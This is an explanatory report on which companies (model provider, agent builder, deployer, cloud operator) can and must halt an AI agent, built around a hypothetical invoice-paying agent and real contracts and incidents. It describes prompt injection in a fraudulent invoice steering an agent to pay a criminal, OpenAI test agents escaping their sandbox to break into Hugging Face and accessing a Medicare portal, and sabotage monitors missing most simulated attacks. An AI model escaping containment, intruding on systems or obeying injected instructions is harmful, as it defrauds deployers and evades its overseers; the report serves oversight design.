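# Who must be able to shut down an AI agent: dividing the duty between model developers, deployers and cloud operators

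## The companies behind a running agent

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task over many steps with little human involvement. While a chatbot returns text, an agent can also send emails, change database records or make payments. Businesses use agents for customer service, programming, recruitment and bookkeeping. Most of these agents depend on more than one company: one trains the model, another builds a product around it, a third uses the product, and often a fourth owns the computers it runs on. When an agent malfunctions, each of these companies can halt some part of it. Legislators in the European Union and the United States now face the question of which companies must be able to do so and which must actually do it.

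### How an agent works

Definitions of "agent" vary, but they have moved closer together. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar description in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026): an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this cycle until the task is done or it needs a human's input. Anthropic counts four components: the model, the tools, the environment in which the agent runs, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around the model.

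An agent that pays a manufacturer's invoices shows how the loop runs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the common uses of agents, describing software that extracts data from a PDF, checks it against a purchase order, routes it for approval and triggers the payment. In outline, an invoice arrives by email, and the harness sends the model a block of text containing its standing instructions, the contents of the invoice and a list of available tools. The model's reply is also text, in this case a request to look up the purchase order. The harness performs the look-up, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The next reply may be a request to pay. The harness can then apply a fixed rule, such as requiring a person's approval for any sum above a certain amount. If the payment passes, the harness signs in to the bank with a stored credential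 (a password or digital key) and sends the instruction.

The model produces only text, which other software turns into a payment. Processing a single invoice may take a dozen separate calls to the model. The model usually retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to store whatever the agent needs to remember. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) argues that many characteristic agent failures, including mishandled credentials and tools with overly broad access, occur in the harness and are hard to manage through controls on the model alone. If Liu is right, the company that trained the model is poorly placed to prevent some of the most likely failures.

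### Three ways to use another company's model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so what the original company can later do about an agent depends heavily on where the weights are.

Most often, the company that trained a model keeps it and runs it on computers the company controls. Customers send text to the model and receive replies through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. Each request includes a key that identifies the paying account.

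A hosted fine-tune is a customer's adapted version of such a model. The customer might supply a few thousand examples of correctly processed invoices, which the model's owner uses to train a variant that handles invoices better. The variant still runs on servers the owner controls, and the customer still calls it with a key. But fine-tuning makes it less clear whose model it is. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that a company which fine-tunes a model on its own data may share the responsibilities of a model developer.

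With an open-weight model, the customer downloads the weights and runs them on its own or rented machines. The company that trained the model plays no part in running it and may not know that the copy exists. The word "open" can mislead, because a product may have an open harness and a closed model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found published framework or harness code for seven of them. One of the seven was OpenAI's Codex, which has a public harness but normally calls OpenAI's models.

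### Companies A, B, C and D

Suppose the invoice agent depends on four companies. Company A, the *model provider*, trains a language model and sells access to it through an API. Company B, the *agent builder*, writes the harness, connects A's model to accounting and banking tools, and sells the result. Company C, the *deployer*, is a manufacturer that runs the agent under its own authority and has given it access to C's bank account. Company D, the *cloud operator*, owns the servers on which C runs B's software.

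| What the agent needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | A. The other companies send text to the model and receive text back. |
| Agent code and instructions | B wrote them; C has a running copy and some settings of its own. |
| Bank credentials | C, which stores them where the harness can use them. |
| Hardware | D, for the agent's software. A's model runs on other machines, which A owns or rents. |
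| Logs | Each company has a different part. A can record requests and replies, C the agent's actions and the bank statements, D machine use and network traffic. B sees what C chooses to send back. |

No company in this arrangement has the whole record. A may hold the text in which the model requested a payment but not know whether the money left the account. C can see that the money left but cannot examine the model that requested the payment. D knows that a program is running and how much computing it uses, but usually knows little about its purpose.

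Chains like this are common. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. One of their case studies, HubSpot's Breeze, is close to the invoice example. HubSpot sells customer-management software to businesses, and Breeze lets those businesses assemble agents by filling in templates. It uses only OpenAI models. Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a "joint product" of the platform and the business that uses it, and note that neither can fully control or see what the other contributed. The business has done part of B's work as well as C's.

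Real chains can also be longer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes the suppliers of the tools an agent calls, and separates companies that offer a platform for building agents from those that build a particular application. C's bank also has a role because it can refuse a payment, even though it has no connection with the AI industry.

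The names for these parties are used inconsistently, and "provider" causes the most confusion. In everyday use, an "AI provider" is the company with the model, which is A. Under the EU's AI Act, B is normally a provider too, because the law treats the model and the system built on it separately. Nannini and colleagues write that an agent on another company's model creates "two distinct regulatory objects", each with its own provider. A sentence such as "the provider must be able to shut the agent down" could therefore oblige A, B or both, depending on who wrote it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act does not define "agent", and that a typical agent contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. "Deployer" is also ambiguous. Shavit and colleagues use "system deployer" for the party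 that builds and operates the system around a model, which covers B and, where C runs the software itself, at least part of C's role.

### What a duty to shut down consists of

"Shut down" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean any of four obligations: to keep the ability to halt an agent, to decide when to use that ability, to obey an official order to halt, or to tell the others affected. Suppose a fraudster hides instructions in a PDF invoice (a "prompt injection") and C's agent begins paying a false supplier.

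The agent can be stopped only if somebody has already built a way to stop it. Most of that work is B's, because B writes the harness, but C has to make sure that its own staff can withdraw the bank credential. This work may not have been done. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents. They found none for four others that could act autonomously, and three of those four (HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) are products on which businesses build their own workflows. The finding rests on public documents, so undocumented controls may exist, but they would be little help to a customer in an emergency. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

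Deciding when to stop the agent is a separate job from maintaining the means to stop it. In the example, that decision falls most naturally on C, which knows its suppliers and can tell a strange payment from a routine one. IMDA's guidance assumes an organisation in this position. It recommends that deployers set a response for each type of alert, so that a minor one waits for a scheduled review while a serious one halts the agent until a person has looked at it. Shavit and colleagues divide the work similarly. They suggest that system deployers could have to guarantee users a shutdown procedure at any time, both for one category of action (by revoking financial credentials, for example) and for the whole agent, including any further agents it has started.

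The case is harder when C cannot or will not act, perhaps because its finance office is closed for the weekend or because C is itself the fraudster. Shavit and colleagues therefore favour having more than one party able to switch an agent off, and name the system deployer and the operator of the data centre or chips. They add that either might bear some responsibility for serious, continuing harm that it could have stopped. But B or D would know much less about what the payments were for, and Shavit and colleagues concede that even a rough awareness of what customers are running raises privacy problems.

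If a court or regulator orders A to stop serving C's agent, A does not need to judge the invoices; it has to identify the right account and comply. That may be difficult if A sees only B's key, which B uses for hundreds of customers. An order to A also does not necessarily bind anyone else. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let the customer choose among models from different companies, so C might keep its agent running on another company's model. The official has to know what each company can do before deciding which one to order, and the company that receives the order may have had no reason to suspect anything.

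After a shutdown, the people affected need to be told. If A cuts off B's key, this affects all of B's customers and the suppliers waiting for payment. A may never have heard of C, so it can warn only B. B can then warn C, and C can tell its bank and suppliers which payments went out. Shavit and colleagues give the smaller example of an agent that stops after sending two of five meeting invitations. They propose that the agent prepare a message in advance, to be sent automatically to the two people already invited. Outsiders also need a way to report problems, since a supplier or a bank may be the first to notice an error. Shavit and colleagues leave open how an outsider should tell a user that an agent is causing harm. IMDA's more modest answer is that users should have a named human contact.

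In a single incident, B could be responsible for giving C a working switch and C for using it, while A could receive the order. B might also have to warn its customers, and C its bank and suppliers. Contracts might settle who does what. IMDA advises deployers to clarify with outside suppliers who has which obligations, and specifically mentions security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection. That list does not include shutdown, although the same guidance elsewhere tells organisations to prepare ways of taking a malfunctioning agent offline. A manufacturer could therefore cover every item on the list in its contracts with B and D and still not know whom to call to shut the agent down.

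### When one company fills several roles

The letters do not always stand for different companies. A business can build an agent for its own staff, which makes it both B and C. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of Block, a financial services company that built an agent to let non-technical employees query its data systems in ordinary language. Block can change the harness without waiting for an outside agent builder, but it still depends on a model provider.

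OpenAI fills more of the roles itself for ChatGPT Agent. It trains the model, writes the software around it and hosts the virtual computer where the agent runs. The customer supplies the task and approves sensitive steps such as a purchase. Staufer and colleagues observe that this could let OpenAI coordinate safety measures from the model through to its use, which companies that build on somebody else's model cannot do.

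The combination is most complete when an AI laboratory runs agents for its own work, for example to write code or test new models. A, B and C are then the same company, and D may be too if the laboratory owns its data centre, so all four duties can then fall on one company. Nobody has to trace an API key through a reseller, and a regulator knows where to send an order. But in the invoice example, A could refuse requests if C ignored a problem, and C could withdraw the bank credential if A's model misbehaved. A laboratory that ignores a problem with its own agent has no customer or supplier that could intervene, except perhaps a cloud operator from which it rents machines. Outsiders are also less likely to find out about the problem. Staufer and colleagues restricted their index to publicly available products and describe the systems that leading AI companies run internally as much more opaque.

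A single company can also have several decision-makers. IMDA recommends dividing responsibility for agents inside an organisation among senior management, product teams, security staff and the employees who use them. A laboratory can therefore have the problem of A, B and C between its own departments, if one team controls the switch and another, under pressure to finish a project, decides whether to use it.

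## What each company can stop, and what keeps running

To halt the invoice agent, company A can refuse to run its model, B can change the software it sells, C can stop its own copy and take back the agent's passwords, and D can switch off the rented server. Each of these steps leaves something running, and most also affect people who have nothing to do with the problem. In the cases below, the agent malfunctions or is deceived by a fraud, but it does not resist being halted.

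### What the model provider can refuse

To revoke access, A sets its servers to return an error instead of the model's reply. The agent's software keeps running on C's computers, but it can no longer use the model. A can apply this refusal narrowly or broadly.

The narrowest block usually covers one key. A might block a key because somebody accidentally published it, spending on it jumped or an outsider complained. Every program that uses the key then fails at its next request, while B's other keys keep working. If B uses one key for all its customers, A cannot cut off C alone.

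Labels on individual requests can solve this. OpenAI recommends that businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that represents one end user without revealing who they are. If misuse comes from a single identifier, OpenAI may temporarily revoke that user's access after human review and warnings, while leaving the rest of the organisation connected. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how to send these labels to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through a gateway, a service that forwards an application's requests to several model providers. But OpenAI does not require the identifiers, and if B leaves them out, A has to cut off either all of B's customers or none.

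Blocking the whole account disables every key B holds with A. It also stops B's other products, even those unrelated to invoices. Some of B's traffic may still get through, because B might also buy access to the same model from a cloud reseller under a different account.

A can also block one pattern of use for all customers without closing any accounts. It does this with classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and suspect. If OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, it may respond to a suspicious request from that customer with an error code reserved for cybersecurity policy. The error can arrive while the model is still sending its reply, so B's harness may have to discard a partial reply.

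OpenAI has extended these checks from what customers ask to what the model does. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes classifiers that examine the Astra model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. People who use ChatGPT or the programming agent Codex may get a chance to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through the API stops. C's finance clerk reaches the model through B's product, which uses the API, so the clerk would see a failed job with no option to review the action unless B had built one. OpenAI also warns that the checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no direct link to cybersecurity. An agent that processes a month's invoices overnight could easily be interrupted in this way.

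A developer can also block a single capability and keep the model available for everything else. OpenAI plans to limit Astra's help with advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Such a restriction would barely affect the invoice agent. A can switch off tools that run on its own servers, such as a built-in web search, but the payment tool is part of B's harness. A could try to make its model stop requesting payments altogether, but that would also disable every legitimate payment agent that uses the model.

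The broadest option is to withdraw a model from everyone, which makes sense when the fault lies in the model itself or when a regulator orders it. OpenAI has written that companies need the ability to "intervene, pause, or roll back" when problems emerge in use. Rolling back to an older model is less disruptive than leaving customers with none, but an agent may behave differently on the older model if B wrote its instructions for the newer one. Copies of the weights that people have already downloaded can still be run after a withdrawal.

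### What the agent builder can switch off

B can be more selective because it wrote the harness. It can disable the payment tool and let the agent keep reading invoices and matching them to purchase orders. It can also withdraw a faulty release and return customers to the previous one. Either change normally applies to all of B's customers, so if B disables the payment tool, even a business whose agent was working properly has to pay its suppliers by hand until B restores it.

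How quickly this works depends on who runs the software. If B hosted the agent, it could turn the tool off in one place. In the example, C runs its own copy on D's servers, so B can turn the tool off itself only if it has already built in a remote setting that reaches every copy. Otherwise, B can only publish a corrected release and ask customers to install it, which will be slow on a Friday evening.

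A remote setting can fail too, because a copy that has lost its connection to B never receives the instruction. In a guide to AI kill switches, the trade publication TechTarget recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode whenever it loses contact with its control system. It also advises designers to push the command to the agent immediately, because an agent that checks for commands at intervals reacts more slowly. C may not want a product that stops paying suppliers every time B's servers go down, so B and C would have to agree on the locked mode in advance.

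### What the deployer can withdraw

To stop its own copy completely, C has to end the running programs, cancel queued work and withdraw the credentials.

To end the programs, C's staff have to find all of them. An agent that divides a job among sub-agents may start each one as a separate process, sometimes on another machine, and a sub-agent can keep working after the process that started it has ended. Many business servers also run software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly. C's staff have to turn that software off, or it will restart the agent within a minute.

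C needs to deal with the queue separately because queued payments can still go out after the agent stops. Each one is a record in a database, and any program with permission to process the queue can pick it up. C can pause the queue instead of deleting it. TechTarget's guide describes a "soft pause", which suspends one session or transaction queue without crashing the agent, so that staff can correct the fault and resume. The guide also covers circuit breakers, which automatically halt part of an agent when a measurement passes a limit. C could set one to hold the queue whenever payments to new bank accounts exceed €20,000 in a day. This rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement and works when the office is closed.

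For an agent that handles money, the credentials matter most. C has to cancel each one with whoever issued it, which may be the bank, the email service or the administrator of the accounting database. Deleting the agent's stored copy may not be enough, since a program that has already signed in can often stay signed in until its session expires. C can also cancel only some credentials, such as those for the bank, and let the agent keep sorting invoices. If C set up the agent to share a login with the payroll software, cancelling that login also stops wage payments.

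Some companies sell these controls together. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This range of options is useful to a deployer like C, which would rather stop one session than all its agents. The product is much less useful if C has also given the agent a password that the product does not manage.

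### Forty payments in the queue

Suppose that on a Friday afternoon a fraudulent invoice with hidden instructions reaches C's agent. The agent has already submitted six payments to the bank. Another 40 are in the queue, of which 25 have passed every check and 15 still need the model to compare the invoice with the purchase order. One sub-agent is updating suppliers' bank details in C's database, and another is emailing suppliers about missing paperwork. At 4 p.m., A responds to a complaint by blocking B's key.

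The sub-agents fail at their next call to the model. The first has changed three of the five supplier records on its list. The second has sent 11 emails, and the replies will arrive in a mailbox that nobody is reading. The 15 unchecked payments stall. The six payments already at the bank will clear as usual, because the bank has a valid instruction from its own customer and no connection with A.

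At 4:02 B's harness switches from A's model to another company's. B may have built in this fallback for a good reason, since model services have outages and customers expect the product to keep working. But the harness stores the agent's memory, so it sends the second model the same text, including the fraudulent invoice. The second model might detect the fraud, but if it doesn't, the 15 stalled payments resume and A cannot stop them.

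B could avoid this by treating a refusal differently from an outage. A model provider can help by returning a separate error code, as OpenAI does for suspected cyber misuse. A harness can then stop and alert C when it receives that code, and switch models only when the service is down. A blocked key may be harder to recognize if it produces the same error as a mistyped one.

At 4:05 the 25 finished payments go out. The program that sends them takes each record from the queue and signs in to the bank. It doesn't need a language model, so A's block doesn't affect it.

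At 4:30 C's finance manager notices unfamiliar account numbers and has the bank cancel the agent's credential. Every payment after that fails, whichever model the harness is using. Only C among the four companies could do this, because the bank issued the credential to C and the harness never sent it to A. C now has at least 31 payments to discuss with the bank, some of them to genuine suppliers. It would have had six if it had cancelled the credential at 4:00.

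C's own stop has the opposite weakness, because it protects only C. Suppose a bug in B's latest release makes the agent treat credit notes as invoices and pay suppliers that actually owe the customer money. C notices, ends its processes, holds its queue and cancels the credential. That stops C's losses, but the same release keeps paying credit notes at B's other customers. A is unlikely to notice, because the requests look like normal bookkeeping. B can stop the payments wherever it has a remote setting, but only after somebody tells it about the problem. If the mistake came from A's model instead, even B's halt would leave some affected agents running, since other agent builders use the same model.

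### Stopping without leaving work half done

An abrupt cutoff does the most harm when it comes between two steps that must both be completed. To pay an invoice, the agent has to send the money and then mark the invoice as paid in C's accounts. If A's refusal arrives in between, the money has gone but the invoice is still marked as unpaid. When C restarts the agent on Monday, the harness finds the invoice and the agent pays it again.

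Engineers try to avoid this by halting in a safe state, where no step is half done, or the records at least show which steps are, so that a person can finish or reverse them. This is fairly easy within C's own database. TechTarget says a rollback can reverse an interrupted transaction and lose only some of its data. But C cannot roll back money that has reached another bank. B can protect against a double payment by giving each invoice a unique reference and having the harness refuse to send the same reference twice. Shavit and colleagues also suggest giving users a ledger of everything their agent has done. They propose it mainly for oversight, but C's staff would also need such a list after an abrupt halt.

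A would struggle to pick a safe moment to stop the agent because it receives each request separately and may be unable to tell a new task from the last step of an old one. It could give B ten minutes' notice before blocking the key, which would let the harness finish what it had started, but in a fraud the delay would also allow another ten minutes of payments. B and C can pick a safer moment because the harness records which step the agent has reached. They can refuse new invoices, complete or cancel the current one, and then stop the agent.

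The shutdown routine should not depend on the model. If the harness calls A's model to summarize unfinished work or draft apologies to suppliers, the routine will fail when A has revoked access. This is a practical reason to prepare the fallback in advance, which Shavit and colleagues note also helps when an agent crashes or loses its internet connection. They concede that a graceful fallback for complicated tasks might require another AI agent. That agent would need a model from a different provider, or A's refusal would stop it too.

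Cancelling every credential first is the quickest way for C to prevent further payments, but the harness then cannot withdraw a pending instruction or email a supplier. If the bank offers the two permissions separately, C could cancel the agent's permission to pay and leave its permission to cancel payments. A few agents should perhaps keep running until someone can take over. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency. For an invoice agent, a late payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one, which favours stopping it immediately.

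### The laboratories' plans for automatic shutdown

Most of these halts require a person to act. After a serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI said it was working to make its halts automatic. Models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Members of Congress, including House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI for an explanation.

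OpenAI replied that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). A fuller version in The Indian Express, *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*, adds that OpenAI promised to monitor more closely the tools its systems use and the steps they follow. Casar (2026), who dates the letter to 31 August, called the response insufficient and criticised OpenAI for not releasing its logs.

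OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five days before the letter, gives more detail. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". As an intermediate step, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the paged staff did not respond. It is also developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

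The 30-minute rule usefully requires staff who are unsure to pause, but it is still slow for software. TechTarget wants a kill switch to take effect in fractions of a second, and C's 25 payments went out within five minutes. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that the process depends on people for now. That fairly describes OpenAI's research work, but OpenAI designed the Astra monitor to stop customers' tasks automatically, so one form of automatic shutdown is further along than the letter might suggest.

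According to Axios, Anthropic has focused more on testing whether AI monitors can detect sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. In its tests for Claude Opus 4.6, the monitoring caught only eight of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and never caught 20 of them. Even an instant shutdown switch connected to that monitor would have left those 20 attacks running. OpenAI's plan depends on the same kind of detection.

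Automation would also not expand what each company can stop. The tests that led to the July incident were OpenAI's own, so a single company controlled the model, the harness and the evaluation. With C's agent, an automatic block by A might come at 3:58 instead of 4:00, but the 25 finished payments would still go out at 4:05.

For an agent arranged like C's, the halts compare as follows.

| Halt | Reach | Speed | Side effects | Blind spot |
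|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blocks one key | Every program that uses the key | Next request | Cuts off all customers who share the key | B's other keys; finished payments in the queue |
| A blocks B's account | All B's keys with A | Next request | Stops B's unrelated products | Other companies' models; the same model through a reseller |
| A blocks a pattern of use | Matching requests from any customer | Before or during a reply | Interrupts similar but legitimate work | Harmful requests that look ordinary |
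| A blocks a capability | Chosen accounts or all customers | Next request | Legitimate users lose the capability | Tools in B's harness |
| A withdraws the model | All customers of that model | Next request | Interrupts every product that uses it | Queues, credentials and downloaded copies |
| B disables a tool | Every copy that receives the setting | Seconds to hours | Customers without the fault lose the tool | Copies without a connection; submitted payments |
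| B withdraws a release | Every copy that B can update | Minutes if B hosts it; otherwise when customers install the change | Customers lose newer features and fixes | Copies that nobody updates |
| C ends processes and sub-agents | The processes C finds | Seconds | Leaves work half done | Queues, automatic restarts and B's other customers |
| C cancels queued jobs | Work not yet submitted | Seconds to minutes | Delays genuine payments | Payments the bank has accepted |
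| C withdraws credentials | Every program that uses them | Depends on the issuer | Locks out other users of the login; hinders clean-up | Open sessions, submitted payments and B's other customers |

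## Noticing trouble and deciding to cut access

On the Friday afternoon described above, C's bank cancelled the agent's credential at 4:30. It would have done so at 3:30 if asked, but the only company that could make the request did not yet know that anything was wrong.

Before an agent is halted, somebody has to notice the problem, work out which account or agent is causing it, and decide that stopping it is worth the disruption. The halt itself may take seconds, but these earlier steps can take days or weeks and often fall to different companies.

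### Who can see what

Every request to A's model passes through servers that A controls, so A can search for patterns across all its customers. Anthropic does this through its Safeguards Team. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn customers it suspects of violations, slow their requests, or suspend or end their access. ConductAtlas's tracking page, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, dates the latest version to 12 November 2026.

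Suppose a fraudster hides the same instructions in invoices to 30 manufacturers whose agents come from different builders. Each manufacturer sees only one odd invoice, but A may receive the same paragraph 30 times in an afternoon, which is a much stronger signal. However, A knows little about any single payment. To A, a request to pay €8,000 into a new account looks the same whether the supplier has changed banks or a criminal has altered the invoice.

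A can also review only the text it has kept. As the previous section noted, OpenAI has agreed with some customers not to retain their data. Anthropic, by contrast, required customers of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to accept 30 days' retention. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defends this as a way to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, but admits that it "carries real costs for us with customers". In ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, the writer was careful about what to use with the model because of the retained history. Thirty days would be long enough to investigate a fraud that C finds in its month-end accounts, but too short for one found in an annual audit.

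Privacy also limits what A can do when it suspects trouble. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* treat prompts and replies as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may show them to its staff and advisers who need to see them, and to others when the law or a court requires it. If A suspected that C's agent was paying a criminal, A could block the key and tell B, but it could not simply forward the conversation to C's bank.

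C sees less text, but it knows its suppliers and its bank account, so it can judge payments that A cannot. Some products also give C its own records. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, may be able to read logs of their colleagues' use and suspend a colleague's access, according to OpenAI's *Service terms*. But C sees only its own agent. If B's latest release pays credit notes by mistake, C cannot tell from its bank statement whether the fault is in B's software or in C's settings. B is more likely to work that out because it will hear the same complaint from several customers.

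C's view doesn't help if C is the wrongdoer. A fraudster who runs an agent to write fake invoices has every credential and log he needs, but he won't report himself. The people he deceives may notice, but they usually cannot tell which model wrote the invoice or whom to call. That leaves A, and perhaps B, to notice from the requests alone.

### What the contracts provide

A normally contracts with B. In Anthropic's commercial terms, B would be the "Customer" and C one of its "Users". B is responsible for everything that happens under its account, must tell Anthropic promptly if it believes somebody has compromised the account, and must answer reasonable questions about how it uses the service. C has no direct relationship with Anthropic under these terms but must follow the usage policy.

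Anthropic reserves the right to suspend service if it reasonably believes that its systems are at risk, that B or one of B's users is breaking the law or the usage policy, or that the law forbids it to provide the service. It may also suspend service if providing it would become materially more expensive, or if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. A cloud operator that hosts A's model could therefore stop C's agent by cutting A off, even though C has never dealt with that operator.

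These grounds fit fraud better than malfunction. An agent that pays credit notes by mistake is probably not breaking the law or the usage policy, and it poses no risk to Anthropic's servers. A might therefore have no clear contractual basis for an immediate suspension, however much money B's customers were losing, and would have to persuade B to act. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end the contract without a stated reason. Ending it for a serious breach also takes 30 days, during which B may fix the problem.

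A suspension has no such waiting period. Anthropic promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, and does not promise to give it beforehand. It may email the notice to whatever address B has registered. The terms don't require Anthropic to tell C, so C learns of the suspension when B passes the message on or when C notices that its invoices are no longer being processed.

The terms let Anthropic suspend access, but they also leave it with little to lose financially if it acts carelessly or too late, though its reputation may matter more. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. For most other claims, its liability excludes lost profits and is limited to the fees B paid over the previous 12 months. If Anthropic fails to suspend and an outsider sues, B has to defend Anthropic against claims arising from B's inputs or from use that violates the policy.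 That might well include a supplier's claim over a fraudulent invoice, because the invoice was part of the input.

A mistaken suspension harms the customer, as a case in April 2026 shows. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that a company lost more than 60 accounts at once, with no explanation and only an online form for appeals. Anthropic later restored the accounts. The only apparent explanation was a false positive, which Tom's Hardware thought an automated system had probably caused. Most of these details come from the customer's complaint on social media, so they are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. But the case shows that A can identify the right organisation and still be wrong about what it is doing.

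Anthropic and OpenAI both assign oversight of agents to their customers. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy follow its policy, including when those agents act through tools or connected systems. OpenAI, in terms updated on 13 November 2026, applies a similar rule to its agentic features, including a product called dots. The user decides how much access and authority to give the agent, and must supervise it in proportion to the possible consequences. The user is also responsible for the payments the agent makes, and must monitor the accounts and promptly raise errors with the bank, which is roughly what C's finance manager was doing at 4:30.

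Neither rule requires C to have a working stop switch. Anthropic does require one for dangerous physical equipment, such as a robot arm or a machine that doses a patient, when the equipment acts on Claude's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic. This is sensible because Anthropic's own suspension would break the connection. The invoice agent moves only money, so the equipment requirement does not apply to it. Anthropic also requires human review of high-risk recommendations, such as a decision on a person's loan or insurance claim, but an ordinary supplier payment would not count as one.

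OpenAI gives itself more freedom over agents and customised chatbots that people publish inside ChatGPT. Either OpenAI or the maker may remove a customised version of ChatGPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. OpenAI also reserves the right to review or remove outside applications connected to ChatGPT, but expressly accepts no obligation to do so. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives businesses somewhat more protection against gradual changes, because it commits OpenAI to emailing customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do.

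Buying the model through a cloud marketplace adds another contract. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller, but the cloud company handles the account and billing. Anthropic may therefore need the cloud company to identify a customer it wants to cut off, and that customer may have to ask both companies why its agent has stopped.

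### How long detection took in three incidents

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic named GTG-1002, only the model provider was in a position to act. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. In a November 2025 report, it attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

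The attackers were running the agent themselves, so there was no honest deployer to raise the alarm. The targets could defend their own networks but could not stop Claude. Anthropic could ban an account within moments of identifying it, but spent most of the ten days finding out which accounts belonged to the campaign and what they had done. The ten days don't include any time the group was active before Anthropic became suspicious. The same people could also return after a ban, because a state-sponsored group is unlikely to obey Anthropic's rule against banned users opening new accounts.

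OpenAI had a different problem in July 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, and then moved to contain them, according to its technical report on the incident.

A similar delay followed an incident involving a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. OpenAI's agents accessed the portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it then took to report it. Either way, the government could not check the portal for damage caused by OpenAI's agents, or ask OpenAI to preserve its logs, until it knew that OpenAI was involved. Some laws set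 deadlines for such reports, but a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does not limit how long the company takes to detect it.

In both OpenAI cases, the company ran the agents itself. The delays were in detection and, in the Medicare case, possibly in reporting. No customer or reseller withheld a warning or hid the account, so the cases are weak evidence about how well a model provider and its customers would cooperate in an emergency. They do show that giving one company every shutdown control does not ensure that it knows when to use them.

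The three delays also measure different things, so ranking the companies by them would be a mistake. Anthropic's runs from suspicion to the end of its investigation, the Hugging Face delay from the attack to its attribution, and the Medicare delay from access to notification. For C's invoice agent, the comparable delay would run from the first fraudulent payment to when the bank credential stopped working. On the Friday afternoon, this took less than a day, mostly because an employee who knew the suppliers was still in the office.

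### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

In the cases so far, the company that cut access had also noticed the problem, but with Claude Fable 5 these roles were split. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness, the US government decided that it justified a halt, and Anthropic had to carry out the halt. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

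| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering one programmer's API requests. |
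| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services follow later. |

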